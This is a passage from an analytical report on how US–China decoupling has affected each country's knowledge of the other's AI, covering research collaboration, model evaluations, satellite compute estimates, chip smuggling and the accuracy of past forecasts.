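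The drop in joint work was only about half as large as the drop among Chinese scientists generally. The chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from about 24.5 percent, while the chance of publishing with a long-standing one rose by 1.5 points. Aghion and colleagues suggest that people with established American partners tended to keep them, while fewer new partnerships formed. If so, the loss of information will have built up slowly. A physicist who has known a colleague in Shanghai for ten years can still ask what is going on there, but whoever takes over when that physicist retires may not have a similar contact.

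In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 2018 the NIH began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, and about 90 percent of the cases involved China. Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with partners in China with 78,086 who had published only with partners in other foreign countries. By 2021 the first group was producing 2.1 percent fewer papers in the main medical database than it otherwise would have, and those papers were receiving 10.1 percent fewer citations.

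Most of these scientists were never under investigation. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, and several said they were less willing to start projects with colleagues in China. Aghion and colleagues cite a separate 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The reason they gave most often was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative.

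The effects are modest, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI. Jia and colleagues looked only at the life sciences, where the NIH has far more influence than in computer science. Aghion and colleagues included computer science as one of 16 fields. AI researchers may have been more cautious than biologists because their subject is more sensitive, or less affected because more of them work for companies that do not depend on federal grants.

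Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, date the break earlier, to 2016. They compared how often research teams in China cited American and British papers across science, engineering and medicine up to 2019. The American share of these teams' references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5 percent of its usual level. The fall was 3.2 points for recent papers among the 1 percent most cited in their field. American teams cited Chinese papers about as often as before, relative to British teams.

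On this evidence, Chinese scientists lost more knowledge of American work than American scientists lost of Chinese work. This seems to conflict with Simon and Wagner's view that Americans lose more because Chinese scientists can still read American journals. But American scientists had less to lose, because they cited little Chinese work even before relations soured. American papers made up roughly a fifth of the references of teams in China, whereas Chinese papers made up about 1.7 percent of the references of American and British teams.

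Scientists can read papers they don't cite, so a fall in citations may not mean they read less. Flynn and colleagues think Chinese scientists did use less American research, because a change in citation habits alone would have affected old and new papers alike. But a Chinese author who wanted to seem less dependent on the United States might drop the most recent and famous American papers first. Fear also seems to have changed what people cite in the United States, where scientists with Chinese names cited less work from China.

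Many of the changes Flynn and colleagues found began before the China Initiative, during Trump's first presidential campaign. They also affected people whom the later rules did not target, such as scientists with Chinese surnames and Western first names, who are likely to be Americans. Flynn and colleagues therefore blame a hostile atmosphere more than any particular restriction. If they are right, lifting the formal restrictions would not by itself restore the contacts. Although the China Initiative has ended, scientists cannot be sure that a later government will not start something similar.

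### Students, researchers and conferences

Flynn and colleagues also traced where people study, using 129,223 CVs that researchers had posted online. They identified ethnically Chinese students by their names. After 2016 these students became 15 percent less likely than others to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who graduated there became 4 percent less likely to take their first job in the country. The shift away from the United States was greatest among students from the best universities. By a rough estimate, 5,760 Chinese students who would have begun an American doctorate between 2016 and 2019 did not.

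Most of these students do not seem to have stayed in China. The share enrolling in other English-speaking countries rose, while the share enrolling in China did not. A student who chooses Toronto over Stanford still learns how Western laboratories work, but Stanford's professors don't learn from that student what researchers in Beijing are working on.

Student exchange also fell after 2019, though the pandemic makes it hard to say how much politics contributed. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25. More than 11,000 American students spent part of their degree in China in 2018–19, but fewer than 500 did in 2022–23. Students provide only a small part of what Washington knows about Chinese AI today, but those who learn Chinese in Beijing often later become the analysts who read Chinese sources.

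More of the best established AI researchers now work in China. MacroPolo, a Chicago research group, studied authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. Much of this shift would have happened without any restrictions, because Chinese universities and companies have grown and now train and employ far more AI researchers.

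Simon and Wagner report that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there. Returning scientists bring detailed knowledge of American laboratories, but it soon goes out of date. An engineer who left California in 2019 knows how Americans built AI before ChatGPT, but has to learn about later developments from old friends and published work.

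Company laboratories in China used to give Americans some of this experience. The World Economic Forum's *US-China tensions* (2025) reports that IBM decided in 2024 to close some of its operations in China and limit its research there, and that Microsoft planned to move some of its AI researchers from China to a new laboratory in Canada. Those researchers take their knowledge of Chinese AI with them, so Microsoft loses little at first. But the company will have more trouble hearing about the next generation of Chinese engineers, whom it would once have hired in Beijing.

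Travel rules have done the most harm to conferences. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City to its main meeting in San Diego, partly because many researchers had trouble getting American visas. Chinese and American researchers still have to choose the same site to meet. Sanctions have had less effect on what scientists can publish, and the IEEE lifted its 2019 ban on Huawei's reviewers within days. If a conference rejected a blacklisted company's papers, the company could still post them online the same day, and participants would lose only the chance to discuss them in person.

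### How much of the frontier do papers and patents cover?

In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian think tank ASPI found that joint research in critical technologies has followed the same path as science generally, and that it peaked in 2019. The United States is still China's largest research partner, so a good deal of joint work remains. It is much less clear how much either side learns from that work about the other's best AI.

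In the 2010s the leading American companies published most of their important AI research, and a Chinese reader could follow it almost as easily as an American one. Those companies now disclose little about how they train their frontier models, and patents do not make up for the missing information. IBM holds more American patents than anyone else in all seven branches of AI that Fang and colleagues ranked, although its models are not among the most capable. Google and Alibaba appear in the rankings, but OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the ten largest holders in any branch in either country.

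Decoupling did not cause most of this secrecy. OpenAI hides its methods from Google as well as from Chinese companies, and would probably do so even if relations with Beijing were excellent. If joint papers returned to their 2017 level, a Chinese official would still learn very little from them about an unreleased OpenAI model. American officials can learn somewhat more about Chinese models without any joint research, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models and describe their methods in some detail.

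An American who has worked with a laboratory at Tsinghua University will know roughly how many chips it has, which of its former students went to DeepSeek, and whether its published results usually hold up. That knowledge would help in judging a surprising claim from a Chinese company, even if the company published nothing. Citation counts do not measure this knowledge, and the measured fall in joint papers could be a poor guide to how much of it has been lost.

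Nobody seems to have measured whether people with such experience judge the other country's science more accurately. Ganguli and MacGarvie (2026), reviewing research on scientific openness in *Science Without Borders?*, point out that economists have studied the benefits of openness for growth and health far more than its consequences for national security. The groups that Aghion and colleagues and Jia and colleagues put together would suit a test. Researchers could ask scientists who kept their partners in the other country, and similar scientists who lost them, to predict what that country's laboratories will achieve in the next year, and see which group's predictions were more accurate.

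## What each side can still observe of the other's AI

An American official can download DeepSeek's newest model and test how good it is, but the download doesn't show the company's abandoned experiments or its dealings with the army. A Chinese official has more trouble testing American models, because American companies keep their best ones on their own servers. The official can still read a good deal about the related building permits, budgets and congressional hearings.

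### Inside an open-weight release

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and posted its weights less than two weeks later. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without Moonshot knowing. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, a figure that a company could exaggerate if it kept the weights private, but that anyone can check in the posted files. The files also show the model's architecture, including the number of layers and how much of the model is used to process each word.

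Many Chinese developers add a technical report, which sometimes lets outsiders check a claim about training. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run with the rule

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where active parameters are those the model uses for each token, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model of December 2024 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It also says that the main run took about 2.8 million hours of work by H800 chips. Each chip would then have done about 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. That is an ordinary rate for training, so the two claims fit together.

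The check has limits, because outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the weights but must rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens, since it did not publish the data. The chip hours in its report also exclude earlier research and experiments, so the total cost of developing V3 could be several times the cost of those hours. A developer can also withhold a stronger model. Alibaba is one of the most prolific publishers of open-weight models, but it did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

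People inside the companies know most of what the downloadable model files leave out. A leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, covered the company's computing infrastructure and how Huawei's hardware compares with Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* attributes the transcript's value largely to how specific Liang was. Analysts could already download DeepSeek's models, but they still had to ask what the company could realistically do with the chips it was said to have.

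### Official tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models. In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) placed it about eight months behind the best American models, with performance close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

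CAISI used a method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question. It estimates the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ, so that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then converts ability into a score on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

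Most of the gap comes from three of the nine tests, on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points or more. These covered computer security, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs in another language. On the other six, V4 came within seven points, and the two models tied at 96 percent on one mathematics competition. Two of the three tests with large gaps used unpublished questions, which a developer cannot easily train a model to answer. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. Both are good reasons to trust its tests more than DeepSeek's selection. But outsiders cannot inspect the unpublished questions, and NIST describes CAISI's work as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. "Eight months" is an average across subjects, and the lag in any one of them could be much longer or shorter.

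CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) required models to build a working attack from a software flaw they were given. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3's developer, Moonshot, had claimed that it performed about as well as the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The testers did not name the American models, so Chinese readers can see that K3 is behind but not which models it was compared with.

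Tests of published weights give only a lower bound on what a developer can do, and early tests may also underestimate what other people will do with the model. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined 189 official American and Chinese models and 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from them. The best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models.

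### Did the restrictions make Chinese AI more open?

If American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models, the restrictions gave Americans one source of information while taking others away. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of that push on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, by counting forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to use or change. Their study covers four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls that October, and the tighter controls of October 2023 and December 2024.

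Around these events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository (one project's collection of code) in the group of language-model projects that Jin and colleagues call China-associated, or about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories. In the US-associated group, they rose by 0.012 per repository, or about one extra fork a week for every 83.

The labels are more precise than the data can support. Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they counted a fork as Chinese if it happened in the hours numbered 0 to 17 and as American if it happened later. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's public records are, the Chinese group includes forks made during Europe's whole working day and, in summer, those made in New York until nearly 2 p.m. The count also doesn't distinguish projects by origin, so a developer in Shanghai who copied code for Meta's Llama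 model would add to the Chinese total.

Even with perfect labels, the timing would not prove that the policies caused the rise. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the controls of December 2024, and developers would have copied related code regardless of US policy. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American factories. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other software. This helps to rule out a general increase in GitHub activity, but not a burst of interest in language models with some other cause. They describe the result only as an association.

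Chinese companies had other reasons to publish. Both governments encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls, and a company little known abroad can win users by giving its model away. Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Moonshot and Z.ai later moved from a mixture of open and closed models towards open ones. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for open-source development. The controls may have strengthened these motives by making American services and chips less dependable, but Chinese companies and officials could still reverse their decisions to support openness.

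For now, Americans do use this source. Researchers in the two countries mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, and researchers at American companies do so too. But American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and worries about official scrutiny keep the names out, so counting mentions in patents probably understates how familiar American engineers are with Chinese AI.

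### Counting chips from orbit

Compute is harder to measure than a published model, but data centres are large and give off heat, which makes them easier to observe. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, worked out the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

Epoch AI bought detailed satellite images for *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and measured the cooling equipment on the roofs. It excluded one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI servers. Four other buildings had enough to remove the heat from computers drawing a total of 286 megawatts. Racks are rarely all full, so the paper applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent, which lowers the estimate to about 216 megawatts. Coloured smears on the images showed that cooling fans were turning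 at three of the buildings by August. The fourth had shown no sign of operating, which left about 170 megawatts in use.

Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip starts work four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Counting each 910C as about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, these chips together provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, which has the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s.

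The 90 percent confidence range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the Colossus figure were exact, Horinger would have about 3 to 12 percent of its capacity, far behind even at the top of the range. The uncertainty matters more for judging what the site can do, since Huawei could train a much larger model at the top of the range than at the bottom. At the central estimate, Horinger is about as large as the world's biggest AI data centre was in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders.

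Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but it may have missed some. It also used a Chinese local government notice about a completion filing in September to help predict when the fourth building would open. If local governments stopped publishing such notices, the satellite images would be harder to interpret.

Chinese analysts can use the same methods on American sites, and they have more documents to work with. Epoch AI publishes a free database that draws on satellite images and public permits. At launch, it covered 13 large American data centres, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Outsiders can also catch an American owner exaggerating. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested Colossus 2 had enough cooling for only 350 megawatts, despite claims that it had reached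 a gigawatt.

### Huawei's output and smuggled chips

The count at Horinger depends on Huawei's sales, and estimates of those differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The research company SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would ship 805,000, as The Decoder reported. Unnamed people cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* expected up to a million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Each 910C contains two dies, so a million would make at most 500,000 of them.

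Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Kessler was talking about production capacity, while SemiAnalysis was counting shipments. Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and the SemiAnalysis figure could include chips assembled from them even if China had no capacity to make advanced dies. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months and Chinese factories to make enough dies by the end of the year, leaving memory as the main shortage. An official who quoted 200,000 and an analyst who quoted 805,000 could both have been right, but they would have given Congress very different ideas of Chinese strength.

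Estimates for 2026 are closer but still far apart. Gulf News's sources expected 1.6 million dies, which would be worth about 600,000 H100s if each were as good as those in a 910C. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or between 155,000 and 400,000 H100s at Cottier and Bye's conversion rate. It put American production at about 6.89 million B300s, according to the Hudson Institute. On either estimate, Huawei makes a small fraction of what American companies do. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion about the next two years. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

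Smuggling is harder still to estimate, because everyone involved has reason to hide it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end is fairly secure, but the upper end depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

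The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and more than one may list the same server. Customs records also show a discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, but the records don't show which chips were in the servers.

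US export controls have made China's legal purchases of AI chips easier to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its least certain figures for chips such as the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before October 2022. Nvidia later made chips only for the Chinese market, and analysts could assume that nearly all legal sales of those went to China. But each ban also increased smuggling, which leaves few records.

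Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian site relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported forecasts that these companies would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Those forecasts came before Washington required licences for large-scale rental. If they were roughly right, an analyst who counted only chips in China would have missed a very large share of the compute Chinese developers could use.

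### Military use and government plans

A chip count shows little about how the chips are used. ChinaTalk also tried to estimate Chinese compute from demand. It assigned 45,000 H100-equivalents to a group that includes government surveillance, industrial systems and uses close to the military, and called this group among the hardest parts of demand to estimate.

Americans therefore rely on documents. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined nearly 350 AI contracts that the Chinese army and state defence companies had awarded in one year. Such contracts show what the army wanted to buy and from whom. They show much less about whether the equipment worked or how soldiers use it, and the most secret purchases are not made public.

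The Pentagon announces large contracts, and Congress publishes much of the defence budget. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese analyst can learn from such announcements which companies work with the American military and roughly how much they might earn. The models' use on classified networks is as secret to that analyst as the Chinese army's systems are to Americans.

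The Chinese government publishes many of its plans for AI because local officials and companies have to carry them out. Jin and colleagues traced official support for openness through the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, several five-year plans and the "AI Plus" policy of 2025. These documents are good evidence of what the state wants to fund, but poor evidence of what China's leaders discuss in private, including whether they mean to reach AGI first. US officials debate more in public, but their intentions can still be hard to predict. A Chinese analyst who read every American statement in the spring of 2025 might still not have foreseen the reversal on H20 sales, quite possibly because US officials had not yet decided on it.

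### What has closed

The Chinese documents that Americans relied on have become harder to get. In May 2023, soon after CNKI cut off foreign subscribers, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing had also begun restricting overseas access to procurement documents and patents. According to its sources, American think-tank reports based on such material had alarmed Chinese officials. If so, some of the closure was deliberate, and the analysts helped cause it by publishing findings that showed Beijing what its open sources revealed.

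China's public records are only partly closed to outsiders. Researchers were still finding contracts for military systems built on DeepSeek's models after 2023, and people inside China can often open web pages that people in Washington cannot. But an American who asks a Chinese colleague to copy such a page may put the colleague at risk under China's widened espionage law. The gaps also make the remaining evidence less reliable. If AI contracts disappear from a database, the army may have bought less AI, or it may have stopped publishing the notices.

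Limits on travel reduce what outsiders can learn from Chinese engineers in conversation. An engineer at Alibaba who needs approval to go abroad can still publish a paper, but will have fewer chances to mention over dinner that a training run failed or that the new Huawei servers keep breaking down. An open-weight release leaves out such facts. The rules do not stop Americans from travelling to China. Moonshot had a stand at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the day after it released Kimi K3, and a visitor could have asked its staff questions there. But the staff would have been among colleagues, and probably aware that a careless answer might keep them from getting approval for their next foreign trip.

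Chinese researchers have lost legal access to many of the best American models. OpenAI and Anthropic bar users in China, and Chinese censors block many foreign chatbots. Some Chinese developers still get through, and Anthropic has traced millions of exchanges to them, but American companies tightened the barriers in November 2026 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) discusses how the tighter barriers and the chip controls could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind. The tighter barriers will also make it harder for them to learn how good the American models are.

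The Chinese side will still have some information about American AI. American companies publish long reports on the models they release, and independent testers rank those models. Chinese developers can also download the open-weight models American companies release, and Jin and colleagues found that they use these extensively. But these sources are less informative than running their own tests on the best American model, as CAISI can do with DeepSeek's.

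### Unreleased American models

American companies often test a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and during that time outsiders learn only what the company chooses to announce. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

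They did tell the US government, and they consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. A Chinese official reading the statement learns that unreleased American models can help find mathematical flaws that the world's cryptographers had missed. The official cannot tell which Chinese systems are exposed, how long Washington has known, or whether American intelligence agencies have used the flaws. A cautious official would prepare for the worst on all three, which would be a sensible response to deliberate American secrecy rather than a misperception.

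The US public was not much better informed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The companies also had to hide the method from criminals, so decoupling explains little of this secrecy, though it may explain why they told one government and not the other.

Both sides face this uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research. A Chinese company could have found the same flaws and told only its own government, and Americans would see no trace of the discovery in its published models.

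### Who can read what

Most Chinese AI researchers read English, because they study it at school and the leading journals and conferences in their field use it. Few American AI researchers read Chinese. Enrolments in Chinese courses at American universities fell from about 61,000 in 2013 to about 46,000 in 2021, according to the Modern Language Association. A Chinese engineer can follow an argument between OpenAI's staff on social media as it happens, while an American usually has to wait for someone to translate a similar argument in Chinese.

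The language barrier matters little for studying Chinese models, because DeepSeek and Moonshot write their main technical reports in English and the weights are the same in any language. It matters far more for following military contracts, local regulations and arguments among Chinese officials and scholars. Translators at CSET and newsletters such as ChinAI have to choose which of these to cover. American translators may get to a hawkish speech sooner than a dull notice about hospital software, so readers who rely on translations could get a distorted picture even if every translation is accurate.

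With AI, an American analyst can now translate a thousand Chinese procurement notices in an afternoon, which was a serious project in 2019. The analyst still has to know which ministries' notices matter and which phrases are standard slogans, and people usually learn that by living in China or working with those who have. AI also doesn't help with pages the analyst can't open, and Beijing closed many Chinese-language databases just as translation was becoming easier.

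A Chinese analyst who reads English can still misunderstand the United States. The American public record is enormous, but it includes company advertising, campaign speeches and officials contradicting one another, so the analyst has to work out what to believe. It also leaves out much of what matters most about the newest models.

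## How accurate American judgements of Chinese AI have been

Some of the many predictions Americans have made about Chinese AI since 2019 can now be checked against test scores. The most useful measure is Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

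Small disagreements about how many months Chinese models trail American ones are not evidence that anyone has misjudged China, because the scores used to measure the gap are uncertain. The gap is the time since an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. Google's best model from March had scored 144.0 and OpenAI's o3, from mid-April, had scored 146.8, so V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. But its score is uncertain by about three points either way. At the low end it would match an OpenAI model ten months older, and at the high end an xAI model less than five months older.

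### Too high, then too low

*What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that the conventional wisdom in July 2019 was that China would soon lead the world in AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Later that year Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that China had already won.

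These warnings rested on real evidence. China had more internet users than any other country, a rising share of the world's AI papers and a national plan to lead the field by 2030. Chinese companies had done extremely well in a US government test of face-recognition software. But the next advances came from large language models, which needed enormous amounts of compute and text, much of it in English. Records of Chinese people's purchases and pictures of their faces mattered much less. Chaillan was wrong, at least about the best models. The commission's ten-year forecast runs until 2031 and could still come true, but China did not pull ahead in the first half of that period.

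Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, told Vanian that people exaggerated China's strength in AI. In an index published the year before, Ding had scored China's AI potential at 17 out of 100 and the United States' at 33. He relied on public Chinese documents that most American commentators did not read, and translated some of them in his newsletter.

By 2023 the sceptics had a larger audience. Congress was considering rules for AI after the release of ChatGPT, and opponents warned that the rules would benefit China. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research, and that Chinese developers already faced much stricter regulation. They concluded that China did not seem "poised to surge ahead", even if new rules slowed American companies.

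As predicted, no Chinese model has taken the lead, but the reasons given for that prediction have held up less well. Strict regulation did not stop Chinese developers from staying within about a year of the best American models, and by 2025 American developers were building on Chinese research too. A reader who took the word "illusion" literally would have underestimated China.

Ding also argued that the best models were the wrong thing to measure. In the Senate testimony *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy, and judged China far from a technological superpower on the second measure. Nobody can yet say whether that judgement was right for AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys. In the first, from 2024, 83 percent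 of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. In the second, from March 2025, companies in the two regions were about level. In the third, from November 2025, 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese.

Schmidt's judgements of the gap between American and Chinese AI changed much more than the gap itself did. In May 2024, three years after his commission's warning, he put the United States two to three years ahead. A year later he co-wrote a *New York Times* article describing China as "at parity or pulling ahead" in several technologies, notably at the AI frontier. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was always shorter than two years but never closed.

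### Forecasts about the chip controls

Supporters of the October 2022 controls expected them to preserve or widen the American lead, because frontier models needed chips that China could neither buy nor make. They were right about the chips, and the largest American data centres still have many times the compute of the largest Chinese ones. But the widening gap in compute did not widen the gap in models as they expected.

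Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has spent much of a 35-year career in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap between the two countries' models narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. He does not explain how he arrived at these figures, and other estimates show a smaller change. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed China's close pursuit to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing abroad and distillation, among other things. On this account, Chinese developers found more ways round the shortage than most supporters of the controls had expected.

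The controls may still have worked, since Chinese models might be level with American ones without them. The best evidence that they worked comes from leaked remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors in May 2026. According to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), Liang blamed the gap mainly on a lack of resources and said DeepSeek's model was only as large as its resources allowed. He was raising money, so he had a reason to stress what more money could buy, but he was not trying to persuade Washington of anything.

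Critics of the controls made the opposite forecast, that China would soon do without American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found the software for Chinese chips unstable and badly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for at least a few more years. The huge orders for Nvidia cards in 2026 support that prediction. Liang, however, told investors that the software was no longer a problem and that the bottleneck was how many chips China could make, according to 凤凰网科技's summary, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

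### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company few Americans had heard of, released a model close to the best American ones. Liang Wenfeng had founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before Washington restricted them. DeepSeek published a great deal in its first 18 months. In January 2024 it described dividing a model into many small "experts", only a few of which are used for any one word. The next month it published the training method it would later use for its reasoning model. In May it released V2, at a price so low that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut theirs. In November it previewed a model that reasoned step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did. On 26 December it released V3, with its weights and a long technical report in English.

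That report contained the figure that later became famous. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips and assumed that each hour cost $2 to rent, so that

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

More than 95 percent of those hours went to the main stage of training, in which the model learns from text. The rest went to teaching it to handle longer documents and to a short final stage. DeepSeek stated in the report that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries and the price of the chips. It could not have covered R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 and released on 20 January. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of training R1 at $294,000.

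Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and many people were comparing the $6 million rental cost of one training run with the billions in American companies' whole budgets for buildings, chips and staff. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost well over $1 billion. Dario Amodei, who was not neutral as head of Anthropic, wrote that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, an estimate of the lag that still looks accurate. He also wrote that V3 cost a good deal less than those models, by about as much as the normal fall in training costs would predict.

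Investors ignored DeepSeek in December 2024, but on Monday 27 January 2025 they concluded from its success that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value that day. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. The investors were wrong, as demand for chips kept growing and Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July.

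President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, accused the company of relying on stolen American technology. The leaders of the House Select Committee on China urged the government to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, and members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices.

Claims about the company's hardware were less reliable than its own report. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which Washington did not allow into China. Wang produced no evidence. SemiAnalysis also arrived at about 50,000 chips, but of several kinds: about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and, for most of the rest, H20s. Since an H20 calculates at only about 15 percent of the speed of an H100, this stock would have been worth

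10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100s,

or half of what Wang claimed. In May 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips. The transcript may be inaccurate, but the figure is close to the SemiAnalysis one once the chips are converted to a common unit.

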